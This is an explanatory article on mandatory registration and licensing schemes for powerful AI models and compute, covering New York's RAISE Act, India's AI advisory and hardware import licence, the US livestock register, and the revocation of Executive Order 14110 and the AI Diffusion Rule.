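# How mandatory registration schemes for powerful AI systems and compute are halted or reshaped after they are introduced

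## Registration and licensing schemes for AI and compute, and what counts as stopping one

A registration scheme for artificial intelligence (AI) requires people who build powerful AI systems, or own the computing hardware behind them, to file information with a public authority. A licensing scheme requires them to get that authority's permission first. China, the European Union and the United States have all adopted filing duties for AI since 2021. Some of those duties have already ended. A US presidential order of October 2023 made developers report their largest projects to the federal government, but a new president revoked it in January 2025.

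Most of the rules concern AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model, which means running a huge number of calculations over data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it.

### What the authority can do with a filing

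Writers on AI policy use "registration", "licensing" and "reporting" loosely, so it helps to distinguish these duties by what happens after a filing. Under registration, the developer files the required information and carries on. The authority keeps the record and may penalize a false or missing filing, but it does not decide whether the activity may go ahead. Under licensing, the developer must wait for approval, which the authority can refuse. A reporting requirement is a duty to send information about a model, a computing cluster or an incident, either once or at intervals. It often accompanies a register, which the authority can use to identify who should be reporting.

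Registration without licensing is common outside AI. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) cite food facilities, which file their names and addresses with the US Food and Drug Administration, and the European rule that anyone who makes or imports more than a tonne of a chemical in a year must register it. Companies register partly so that people with a claim against them know whom to sue. Licences determine who may do an activity at all, as with practising medicine or manufacturing drugs. McKernon and colleagues wanted AI models to be registered but not licensed, because they thought safety testing was too immature to justify refusing a licence.

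Some advocate the stricter option of licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a government licence to release a highly capable model widely, and possibly another to develop one, since thieves can steal a model and developers can use it internally well before its release. It compares this with the licensing of air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. An American licensing law would also have to survive in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how vulnerable model licensing is to challenges under the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law.

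Registration and licensing overlap in practice. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed what it called simple registration, with confidential filing. It also proposed making it unlawful to use an unregistered model and removing developers from the registry if they filed inadequate or deceptive information. An authority with both powers can take a model off the market much as a licensing body can, but only for faulty filings, not because it considers the model dangerous.

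A government can also control releases in a way that works like licensing, even without a licensing law. Pre-release vetting in the United States is voluntary, but on 12 June 2026 the government issued an export-control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. *Check Before Launch*, a paper by the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory vetting, treats the episode as opaque and ad hoc.

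### What sets off the duty

A scheme can apply to developers, individual models, computing clusters (sets of chips linked closely enough to work on one task) or shipments of chips, which export-control law can regulate at the point of sale abroad. A list of developers is short and changes slowly. With a record of clusters or shipments, the authority can see where computing capacity is before anyone has trained anything on it.

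The law then has to specify whom it covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a measured quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The most common quantity is training operations, the total number of calculations used to train a model, often abbreviated to FLOP. People regularly confuse this total with operations per second, which measure the speed of hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that 10^26 operations had become the standard threshold by 2025, and that only a few companies could reach it, once or twice a year.

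The table below draws on McKernon and colleagues for the Chinese register and the European register of high-risk systems. The compute figures for the United States, the European Union and California come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and the cluster figure comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

| Scheme | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
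| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | More than 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data; clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Reports to the federal government |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^25 training operations | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
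| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended use, for example in education, migration or law enforcement | Registration of basic contact details |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Published safety information and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 training operations and, for registration, group revenue above $500 million | Disclosure statement |
| China's algorithm registry | Generating synthetic content, or a capacity to shape opinion or mobilise people | Filing within ten days of publication, with a self-assessment |

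Some proposals would cover much smaller training runs and clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI. The plan with the lowest threshold would license or monitor training runs starting at 10^22 operations, and would cover clusters as small as sixteen Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a Californian bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations as a rough proxy for the generation of models that would follow GPT-4. Nobody derived the figure from evidence of danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think the proxy was already becoming less reliable. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved mainly by using more computation to answer each question. The smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at coding and almost certainly fell below the threshold. *Beyond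 Training* (2026) estimates that a capability that normally takes 10^26 operations to train may take only 10^24 if the developer lets the model make repeated attempts or reason at greater length. Neither the American order nor the EU's Act counts this additional computation when the model is in use.

A fixed compute threshold that catches nobody one year may catch mid-sized firms a few years later, and either result gives a legislature reason to reopen the scheme. In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues found no model above 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, which is a tenfold rise in twenty months.

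Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model's computation total should include computation spent on generating artificial training data, or on runs that failed and had to restart. New York's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that adjusts a finished model) along with the original run, but has no express rule on artificial data or failed runs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research. New York and California use revenue as a second test, alongside the number of operations used in training. Revenue is easy to audit, but a well-funded laboratory with few sales stays outside New York's register however large its model. The EU's register of high-risk systems is based on intended use, regardless of size, so it can cover a small program that marks school examinations.

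### New York's disclosure statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, contains a register small enough to set out in full. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, the product of negotiation with legislators, on 27 March 2026. The text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer as the developer of such a model whose group had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Under section 1428, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of oversight. The statement must give:

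- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners, which for a privately held company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more, now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded one only holders of 50% or more;
- three contacts, to answer inquiries from the state.

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the filed information changes materially. The state publishes a list of those who have filed, without their contact details.

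A developer that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the minimum revenue at which the duty applies. The Act also lets the state's Attorney General seek larger penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to transmit a required document. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads that power as covering the disclosure statement. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* stresses that the daily penalty is a separate provision.

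Section 1428 is a registration scheme because it gives the state no ground for rejecting a complete and truthful statement, although, like a licence, it forbids an activity until the statement is filed. The duty could still grow without a new vote in the legislature, because the state office in charge decides what information the form requires and section 1429 allows it to consider further reporting requirements.

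New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Companies must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. It is unclear how strictly the state will act against companies that don't register. A spokesperson declined to give details, The Paypers reported.

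### What registers are for, and what critics fear

Hadfield and colleagues argued for a register in 2023 because governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the largest models. A register would show officials who is training such models and help them enforce existing laws, such as export controls and the ban on biological weapons. They also expected it to distinguish companies willing to comply with a light duty from those that go out of their way to avoid it. McKernon and colleagues add that running a register would build technical knowledge inside government.

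Registration also carries risks. A register can hold trade secrets and descriptions of training methods that a careless or hostile reader could copy. Frequent or detailed filings take up time for both registrants and regulators, and without penalties the entries may be worthless. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that registration criteria would track risk, and they expect problems with evasion and with coordination between agencies.

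Licensing draws stronger objections than registration. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that established firms can absorb the cost of prior approval far more easily than start-ups, and that a government certificate would give at most a false sense of security. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford HAI's summary of work by Guha and colleagues, warns that many concerns about licensing also apply to registration.

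Some opponents of a short registration form object to what may follow it. Hadfield and colleagues call registration a foundational step towards licensing wherever policymakers see a need for licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a foot in the door for excessive regulation, but they list licences, mandatory off-switches and, in extreme cases, pauses in development among the things it could make possible. New York's statement asks for names, addresses and owners, so the complaint about trade secrets is weak. The worry about later expansion is stronger, given the powers DIGIT holds.

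### Stages and outcomes

A scheme can be stopped once an authority has formally issued it, which means enactment for a statute and publication in final form for an agency's rule. Many schemes then wait for a start date. New York's register is at this stage in December 2026, so repealing it now would remove a duty before it binds companies. Once a scheme is in force, stopping it also raises the question of what happens to its records. Once the scheme is enforced, a company may have a penalty or a refused application to contest, which gives a court a concrete dispute to decide.

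Halting a scheme means ending the duties it imposes. A legislature can do this by repealing the scheme, a president or agency by revoking it, and a court by issuing an order such as vacatur, which sets a rule aside. In the United States, federal law can also displace a state's scheme through preemption. Officials can also announce that they will not enforce a rule that remains legally in place. They can adopt or reverse this policy of non-enforcement quickly, and people disagree about how easy either should be.

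An authority can narrow a scheme without halting it, so that fewer people must register, or they file less, or they risk less by not filing. A court might also narrow a scheme by striking down a single clause. The RAISE Act, for example, provides that the rest of the law remains in force if one part is struck down. An authority can also delay the start, as New York did when it changed the RAISE Act's effective date from ninety days after enactment to a fixed date in 2027, or replace the scheme with a different duty. Some schemes are challenged but retained unchanged, and a few return after a halt and count as restored. One scheme can go through several of these outcomes in turn.

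A bill that fails before adoption does not count as a stopped scheme. California's SB 1047, which Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit safety plans. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, so no developer ever had to file anything under it.

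## Agencies that withdraw a scheme after public criticism

An agency that issued a scheme on its own authority can usually withdraw it without waiting for a court or a legislature. India's government has retreated this way twice over AI and computing hardware. In October 2023 it replaced a planned licence for importing computers and servers with an authorisation that importers could get for almost any quantity. In March 2024 it dropped a demand that companies get permission before offering untested AI models to the public, two weeks after making it. The US Department of Agriculture abandoned a national system for registering farms and tracking livestock in 2010. Critics attacked all three schemes, but in each case the government also had other reasons to retreat.

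### How criticism reaches an agency

In an orderly process, the agency publishes a draft for comment and can change the text before anyone has to comply. If it skips this consultation, critics object after the scheme is published, through newspapers, trade association letters, legal commentary and complaints from foreign governments whose exporters stand to lose sales.

Trade associations often supply facts that officials lack, such as how long an application takes and what the delay costs. Lawyers examine whether the agency had the power to act. A foreign government can raise the matter in talks between ministers or at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which a company cannot do itself.

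An agency is most likely to withdraw a scheme when it has weak legal authority for it and consulted nobody beforehand. Without consultation, officials discover practical faults only after the scheme is public, and opponents who disagree with each other about the policy can still agree that they should have been consulted. If the legal authority is weak, a company has a fair chance of winning in court, so the agency can't be confident of enforcing the scheme and loses little by withdrawing it.

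### India's permission rule for AI models

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) made its demand in an advisory, a letter telling companies how to comply with existing law. The advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), issued on 1 March, applied to "intermediaries / platforms". Under Indian law, an intermediary is a business that stores or transmits other people's information, such as a search engine, online marketplace or social network. It is not liable for what its users post as long as it meets the due-diligence duties in rules from 2021.

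The advisory went well beyond those duties. Anyone offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users on the "Indian Internet" needed the government's "explicit permission". This amounted to licensing, although the advisory did not use that word. Providers also had to label the models' output as possibly unreliable. Companies had to comply immediately and report their actions to the ministry within 15 days.

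Shortly before the advisory, a journalist had asked Google's chatbot Gemini about Prime Minister Narendra Modi and fascism. Gemini replied that some experts had characterised Modi's policies as fascist, The Wire reported. The Internet Governance Project reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for information technology, called Gemini's handling of the question malicious and a breach of the intermediary rules and criminal law. It presents the advisory as a response to the episode. A general election was weeks away. MeitY had already written to platforms about misinformation in December 2023, so the Gemini answer probably does more to explain the permission clause than the clauses on deepfakes.

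Start-ups immediately warned that the rule could put young companies out of business and favour large firms with staff to handle compliance (Nachiappan, 2024, *India's Nimble AI Approach*). Others in the industry spoke of a "license-raj", after the permits that once governed much of Indian business. Foreign technology firms questioned whether the rule was workable.

Lawyers questioned the advisory's legal basis. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, pointed out that MeitY had cited no specific statutory provision for it, and that the permission clause was arguably an overreach because the Information Technology Act gave the ministry no power to license AI. The Internet Governance Project doubted that the 2021 rules covered AI models and thought a court challenge possible. The permission clause was also hard to obey, because India had no testing standard or recognised laboratory for showing that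 a model had been adequately tested, and MeitY had not explained what an applicant should submit or how it would decide.

Chandrasekhar then posted on X that the advisory applied only to significant platforms and that start-ups did not need permission. This made the rules less clear, because the advisory itself drew no distinction by size and, as Tripathy noted, a minister's social media posts have no statutory effect. Exempting small companies also fitted the stated concern poorly. The Internet Governance Project cited Krutrim, a newly launched Indian chatbot that produced inaccurate and invented answers but drew far less official attention than Gemini.

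On 15 March MeitY issued a new advisory that superseded the first. It removed the need for government permission and the 15-day status report, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and Lexplosion, an Indian compliance firm, both record. These duties stayed:

- labelling untested or unreliable models to warn users that the output may be wrong, with a consent pop-up as a further means of telling them;
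- preventing users from creating or sharing unlawful content with AI;
- preventing bias, discrimination and threats to the electoral process;
- telling users what may happen to them if they share unlawful material;
- marking synthetic text, audio and video that could serve as misinformation with a permanent identifier, so that its origin can be traced.

Inc42 reported that companies still had to comply immediately. The first advisory already included a threat to prosecute platforms and users under the Information Technology Act and other criminal laws, although IAPP reads the second as expanding the penalties.

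Advisories are not binding in India, but the surviving duties on unlawful content and on informing users had legal force because they restated the 2021 rules. An intermediary that broke those rules could lose its protection from liability. The duties on bias and permanent identifiers had much less legal force, and Tripathy considered them onerous and not detailed enough to comply with. MeitY kept them anyway, so it did not simply cut every duty that lacked a firm legal basis.

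The case that criticism caused this withdrawal is strong. The second advisory came only fourteen days after the first, and the government did not change in between. MeitY was still concerned about the election, since it kept the clause on elections. Tripathy attributes the revision to public debate. Start-ups seem to have had the most influence at first, because the minister's initial concession went to them, but the final version also freed Google and the other large platforms from having to seek permission.

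### India's licence for laptops and servers

Seven months earlier, another part of the Indian government had tried to license computing hardware directly. On 3 August 2023, the Directorate General of Foreign Trade (DGFT), part of the commerce ministry, issued a notification that moved laptops, tablets, some desktop computers and servers from "Free" to "Restricted", which meant that importers needed a licence with immediate effect. The exemptions covered only a single personal device that arrived by post or courier, up to 20 machines per consignment for purposes such as research, testing or repair, and computers that were an essential part of larger capital equipment. TaxGuru (2023), an Indian tax and law site, reproduces the text of the notification.

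The rule covered servers used in data centres, so it could have slowed the supply of compute to Indian AI developers. It also had a much firmer legal basis than the later AI advisory. DGFT cited sections 3 and 5 of the Foreign Trade (Development and Regulation) Act of 1992 as its authority to amend the country's import policy.

The notification gave no reason for the change. India Today NE's *India's decision to introduce licence requirement for laptops, PC import* (2023) reports that Chandrasekhar explained it in posts the next day. He said the government wanted trusted hardware, less dependence on imports and more manufacturing at home. He denied that this was a return to the licence raj.

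That same day, 4 August, DGFT postponed the licence requirement to 1 November in a second notification, which TaxGuru also reproduces. The accounting firm Grant Thornton attributes the delay to representations from businesses.

The postponement gave opponents three months. *Top US firms decry India's PC import curbs* (Free Malaysia Today, 2023) reported that eight American trade groups, with members including Apple and Intel, had asked US officials to press India to reconsider. In their letter of 15 August, published by the US foreign-trade association NFTC (2023), the groups complained that India had acted "with no prior notice or public consultation".

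Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, wrote to DGFT on 24 August with more practical objections. According to its *Feedback to DGFT on import licence requirement for laptops, computers, tablets, servers* (2023), import licences already took 7 to 12 weeks, partly because the committee that considered them met once a month. Companies needed another two or three weeks to negotiate an order and four to receive it, so the licence would stretch the whole cycle to 13 to 19 weeks. Applicants also had to state the model number, which manufacturers often confirmed only late in production, and could not appeal against a refusal.

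Nasscom asked for decisions within 4 to 6 days, bulk licences valid for a set period, and monitoring after import instead of detailed scrutiny beforehand. It also wanted data centres exempted until Indian factories could make enough high-capacity servers, because the machines they needed were not available in India.

US Trade Representative Katherine Tai also raised concerns with India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, on 26 August and said that stakeholders needed a chance to comment, according to USTR's *Readout of Ambassador Katherine Tai's Meeting with India's Minister of Commerce* (2023). She was blunter in private, telling Goyal that the United States wanted India to "rescind the requirement", according to Kalra, Lawder and Acharya's *India 'screwed up'*, a Reuters report that draws on emails released under a US open-records request. An American diplomat in New Delhi wrote to colleagues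 that India's IT ministry had admitted its mistake. In October the United States, China and South Korea raised the rule at the WTO, The Wire reported.

On 14 October Commerce Secretary Sunil Barthwal announced that the government would monitor imports rather than restrict them, as India Today NE's *India eases import restrictions on laptops and computers, shifts focus to monitoring* (2023) reported. Five days later DGFT's *Implementation of Import Management Systems for IT Hardware* (2023) set out the replacement. Importers would still need an authorisation, but they could apply for several, each valid until 30 September 2024, and could change the quantity later if the total value stayed the same. EY's *DGFT amends Import Policy Conditions for import of computers, laptops, tablets* (2023) adds that components and spare parts remained unrestricted.

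India Seatrade News quoted an official as saying that the government would at first authorise whatever quantity the industry wanted, though it might set quotas later. It also reported that importers brought in $8.4 billion of hardware in the financial year 2023–24, out of about $9.5 billion authorised. The authorised total therefore did not hold imports down.

Nasscom won something close to bulk licensing and monitoring, but not the exemption for data centres. It had also asked DGFT to exempt computers that were themselves capital goods, such as data-centre servers. EY reports that DGFT exempted only hardware essential to other capital goods.

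The October system therefore narrowed the licence requirement, but importers still need permission for commercial shipments of servers, even if officials grant it freely and use the process mainly to collect information. DGFT's *Procedure for implementation of Import Management System* (2025) extends the arrangement through 2026, with current authorisations expiring on 31 December. The document still cites the notification of August 2023 as the source of the restriction, and it lets DGFT amend, suspend or withdraw the procedure at any time.

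A trade agreement could change this. In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* of February 2026, India agreed to eliminate restrictive import licensing procedures that delay American information technology goods or limit their quantity. The two governments had not signed the agreement as of 18 November, according to Republic World's *India-US Trade Deal Signing Awaits New US Tariff Framework, Says Commerce Secretary*. Even after signing, India could argue that a system that approves requests quickly and in full is not restrictive.

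Kalra and colleagues present the 2023 reversal as a rare success for American lobbying, but three Indian officials told them that the government changed course because it realised India did not yet make many laptops and tablets. The dates are also evidence against the strongest version of the lobbying account, since DGFT postponed the licence eleven days before the American associations wrote their letter and about three weeks before Tai met Goyal. India had also resisted American companies on other occasions, for instance when it made Visa and Mastercard store data locally.

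However, the officials' explanation does not rule out criticism as a cause. Nasscom had told DGFT in August that India could not supply the servers its data centres needed, so the shortage of local production was also one of the critics' arguments. Companies' complaints probably caused the postponement, and pressure from companies and Washington probably changed the form of the licence. The policy's aim did not change, and when ministries prepared to review the system in late 2025, *Talks to begin on continuance of IT hardware import-management system* (Nandi, 2025) reported that their decision would depend on domestic production as well as American reservations.

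The US trade representative's office was also still reporting exporters' concern about consultation in March 2025, according to India Seatrade News.

### The American livestock register

USDA's National Animal Identification System (NAIS) shows what can happen when an agency holds public hearings only after years of work on a scheme. USDA proposed the system in 2002 and began spending money on it in 2004. The system was meant to help veterinarians contain outbreaks by quickly tracing a sick animal to every place it had been. The first stage was a register of premises where people kept livestock.

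Participation was voluntary at the federal level, which makes NAIS an imperfect comparison with the Indian schemes. A farmer who disliked it could simply stay out, and most did. About 500,000 producers took part, or 36% of the total, according to AVMA's *USDA scraps NAIS, plans to develop state-based tracing system* (2010), a report by the American Veterinary Medical Association. The Congressional Research Service's *Animal Identification and Traceability* gives the share of eligible premises that had registered for each kind of animal:

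| Animal | Premises registered |
|---|---|
| Poultry | 95% |
| Sheep | 95% |
| Swine | 80% |
| Goats | 60% |
| Horses | 50% |
| Cattle | 18% |

The poultry and pork industries had endorsed a compulsory national system in general terms. Cattle producers resisted most strongly, and some saw the register as a costly government intrusion into their private affairs. USDA concluded that the system could not control disease with so few cattle premises registered.

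Tom Vilsack, who became agriculture secretary in 2009, asked for public comments on NAIS that May. AVMA's *Ag department leaders seek comments on animal ID system* (2009) lists the concerns Vilsack already recognised: cost, privacy, confidentiality, liability and the effect on small farmers. USDA then held 15 listening sessions around the country and received thousands of comments. More than eight in ten participants opposed NAIS, according to Food Safety News (2010). Some objected on religious grounds, and others thought existing identification schemes were good enough. Many said a system covering every animal in the country would exceed USDA's constitutional authority.

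Agriculture Secretary Tom Vilsack abandoned the National Animal Identification System (NAIS) on 5 February 2010, after USDA had spent $120 million to $150 million on it, depending on the estimate. The Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund's *USDA Announces New Framework For Animal Traceability* (2010), which gives the view of the scheme's opponents, reports that Vilsack told interested groups on a call that the system had received a "failing grade".

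At a public meeting in Salt Lake City later that year, an official from APHIS, the USDA service responsible for animal health, attributed the decision to what the department had heard in the listening sessions. But the scheme was in trouble before the sessions began. Participation was about 35% in May 2009, and leaders of key committees in Congress, frustrated by slow progress, had been cutting its funding since 2008. A new administration had also taken office, which gave Vilsack less reason than a predecessor would have had to defend the money already spent. A similar change of administration later ended the US chip licensing rule.

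The people at the sessions were also not a fair sample of livestock owners, since opponents had more reason to travel to a meeting than a poultry farmer who had registered years before. The sessions probably gave Vilsack a public justification for ending a scheme that was already failing. Criticism at the meetings still mattered, but cattle producers' refusal to register did the scheme more damage.

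USDA developed the replacement differently. It set up a working group with state and tribal officials, and in 2010 it held a forum for animal health officials in March and five public meetings between May and July. It published its preliminary thinking in August, then held three more public meetings. The new framework, Animal Disease Traceability, let each state or tribal nation decide how closely to track animals within its borders and keep the data. Federal rules would cover only livestock that crossed state lines. Those animals would generally need official identification and a veterinary certificate, with exemptions for some, such as cattle going straight to slaughter.

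The replacement was stricter than NAIS for the animals it covered, because it would make identification compulsory. It also had clearer legal support, since the Animal Health Protection Act gave the secretary of agriculture power to regulate livestock movement between states.

The American Association of Swine Veterinarians thought USDA had given up too much. Its *Animal identification* warned that the change left the country's livestock vulnerable. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee had estimated in 2009 that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease could cost the cattle industry $30 billion to $100 billion. Under the new plan, federal rules would let officials trace an infected cow to the state it came from, but finding the farm could depend on what that state had chosen to record.

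## Reversal by a new administration: United States rules on large models and AI chips

Donald Trump's administration ended two federal AI schemes inherited from Joe Biden's. On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had required developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters. The second scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send advanced chips or the most advanced models to any country, with exceptions for close allies. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not delete it from the regulations until November 2026.

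### Revocation, non-enforcement and rescission

To repeal a statute, Congress must pass another one, which usually needs the president's signature. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so a successor can cancel it in a day without a vote, a consultation or a stated reason. Revoking the order leaves in place any regulations that agencies have already issued. It also leaves in place any statute the president relied on, so a later president can use the same power again.

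An agency's final rule becomes part of the Code of Federal Regulations. To rescind it formally, the agency publishes a second rule that removes the text. Most agencies must first propose the removal, invite comments and give their reasons, which can take a year or more. Congress exempted export controls from most of these steps. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, can therefore issue an interim final rule that takes effect immediately and is open to comment afterwards, and it can rescind a rule just as quickly.

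Choosing not to enforce a rule is even quicker, and American courts rarely question that choice. But the rule stays on the books, so a company that ignores it is relying on the government's promise not to enforce it. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information about "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. BIS set out the details in a proposed rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September 2024. Developers had to report:

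- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and any steps taken in response.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The reporting requirement did not authorize Commerce to block training runs.

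The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a mandatory survey of developers on 26 January 2024. The proposed rule would have made reporting a continuing requirement. A company would have had to email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it planned a reportable activity in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from its filing and seven days to clarify an answer. After filing, it would have to report every quarter, even if nothing had changed, until it had reported nothing new for seven quarters in a row.

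BIS kept the order's thresholds for models and clusters, except that it wanted to raise the networking speed that defined a cluster to 300 gigabits per second. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10^26 operations. That assumes every chip runs at its theoretical maximum, but chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the run would take 29 days. A developer could therefore start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly filings, so if developers had to report only past activity, BIS would often have learned about a model after its training had ended. BIS avoided this by asking for six months of plans.

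Each threshold also covered cases that the other missed. A cluster half as powerful would not have been reportable, but at the same 40 per cent utilisation it could have performed 10^26 operations in about 58 days, and the developer would have had to report that training run.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the new survey would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a response from the Center for Data Innovation think tank, criticised the reliance on computing thresholds. To address such problems, BIS said it would update the thresholds as the technology changed.

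### Was the Defense Production Act a sound basis?

Congress had not passed a law requiring AI developers to report anything, so Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president secure supplies for national defence. One section lets the president obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already used it to survey other industries.

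Critics, including Republicans in Congress, thought Biden was stretching a law about wartime production to regulate commercial software. The government was not ordering anything from the developers, and most of their customers were not military. The demand for safety-test results seemed especially remote from production. The Bureau of Industry and Security made this objection easier to argue when it announced the proposal, because it called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like product regulation than an industrial survey.

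BIS justified the requirement more fully in the proposed rule. It argued that makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether it could rely on them. Testing and security are relevant to defence supply because a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can tamper with is a poor component for a weapon. BIS also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who had them. The Act's definition of national defence supports this argument because it includes homeland security as well as military production.

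Another objection was that BIS was proposing quarterly reports with no end date, whereas an industry survey normally covers one sector at one time. The Act does not limit how long reporting can last, however, and it allows the president to require both reports and record-keeping.

BIS had the stronger argument on the wording, at least for clusters, ownership and security. Its case was weaker for the catch-all demand for "other information" about safety and reliability, which could have grown into general supervision of the industry. An opponent could also have argued that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of great economic importance, but that argument would have been hard to apply to a form for at most 15 large companies. No court ruled on the matter before Trump revoked the order.

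### What the revocation left behind

In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked it along with dozens of Biden's other directives. Three days later, he issued a second order directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new administration's policy.

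BIS closed comments on its proposed rule on 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final version before the revocation. The quarterly duty therefore never bound any company, and in practice the revocation ended only the survey. If BIS had finished sooner, the duty would have been in the Code of Federal Regulations. The new administration could still have removed it, but that would have required a further step. It could also have announced non-enforcement in the meantime.

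The proposed AI reporting requirement stayed on the Commerce Department's agenda after the order was revoked. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reproduced the department's latest list of planned rules, which still included the requirement at the "final rule stage". This was probably neglect rather than a plan to revive it. An agenda entry has no legal force, and the draft cited the revoked order as part of its authority. It is unclear what happened to the proposal after that.

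By the time BIS proposed the rule, Commerce had already collected initial survey responses from major AI developers and compute providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. It is not clear whether the department kept, used or destroyed them. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. That protection is statutory, so it survived the revocation. The responses described the industry's plans in early 2024, so they would have dated quickly.

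The president also kept the power to demand such information. A later administration could survey developers again without asking Congress, although in 2026 the federal government chose voluntary arrangements for access to models before release.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The United States already required licences to send advanced AI chips to China and most of the Middle East. The new rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world and then relaxed it for favoured buyers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, describes three tiers of countries:

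| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan | No licence for buyers based there that certified how they would use the chips | No licence for companies based there that stored the weights securely |
| 2 | All other countries, more than 100 of them | Licence normally granted until the country reached its cap, then refused | Licence normally refused |
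| 3 | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

A buyer's headquarters mattered as well as its location. A Chinese company's subsidiary in France, for example, was treated as Chinese.

BIS expressed the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Each Tier 2 country could receive 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and twice that if its government gave the United States certain assurances. For eight-bit operations, the standard allowance for an entire country was almost exactly 10^20 operations per second, about the size of a single cluster that a company would have had to report under Executive Order 14110.

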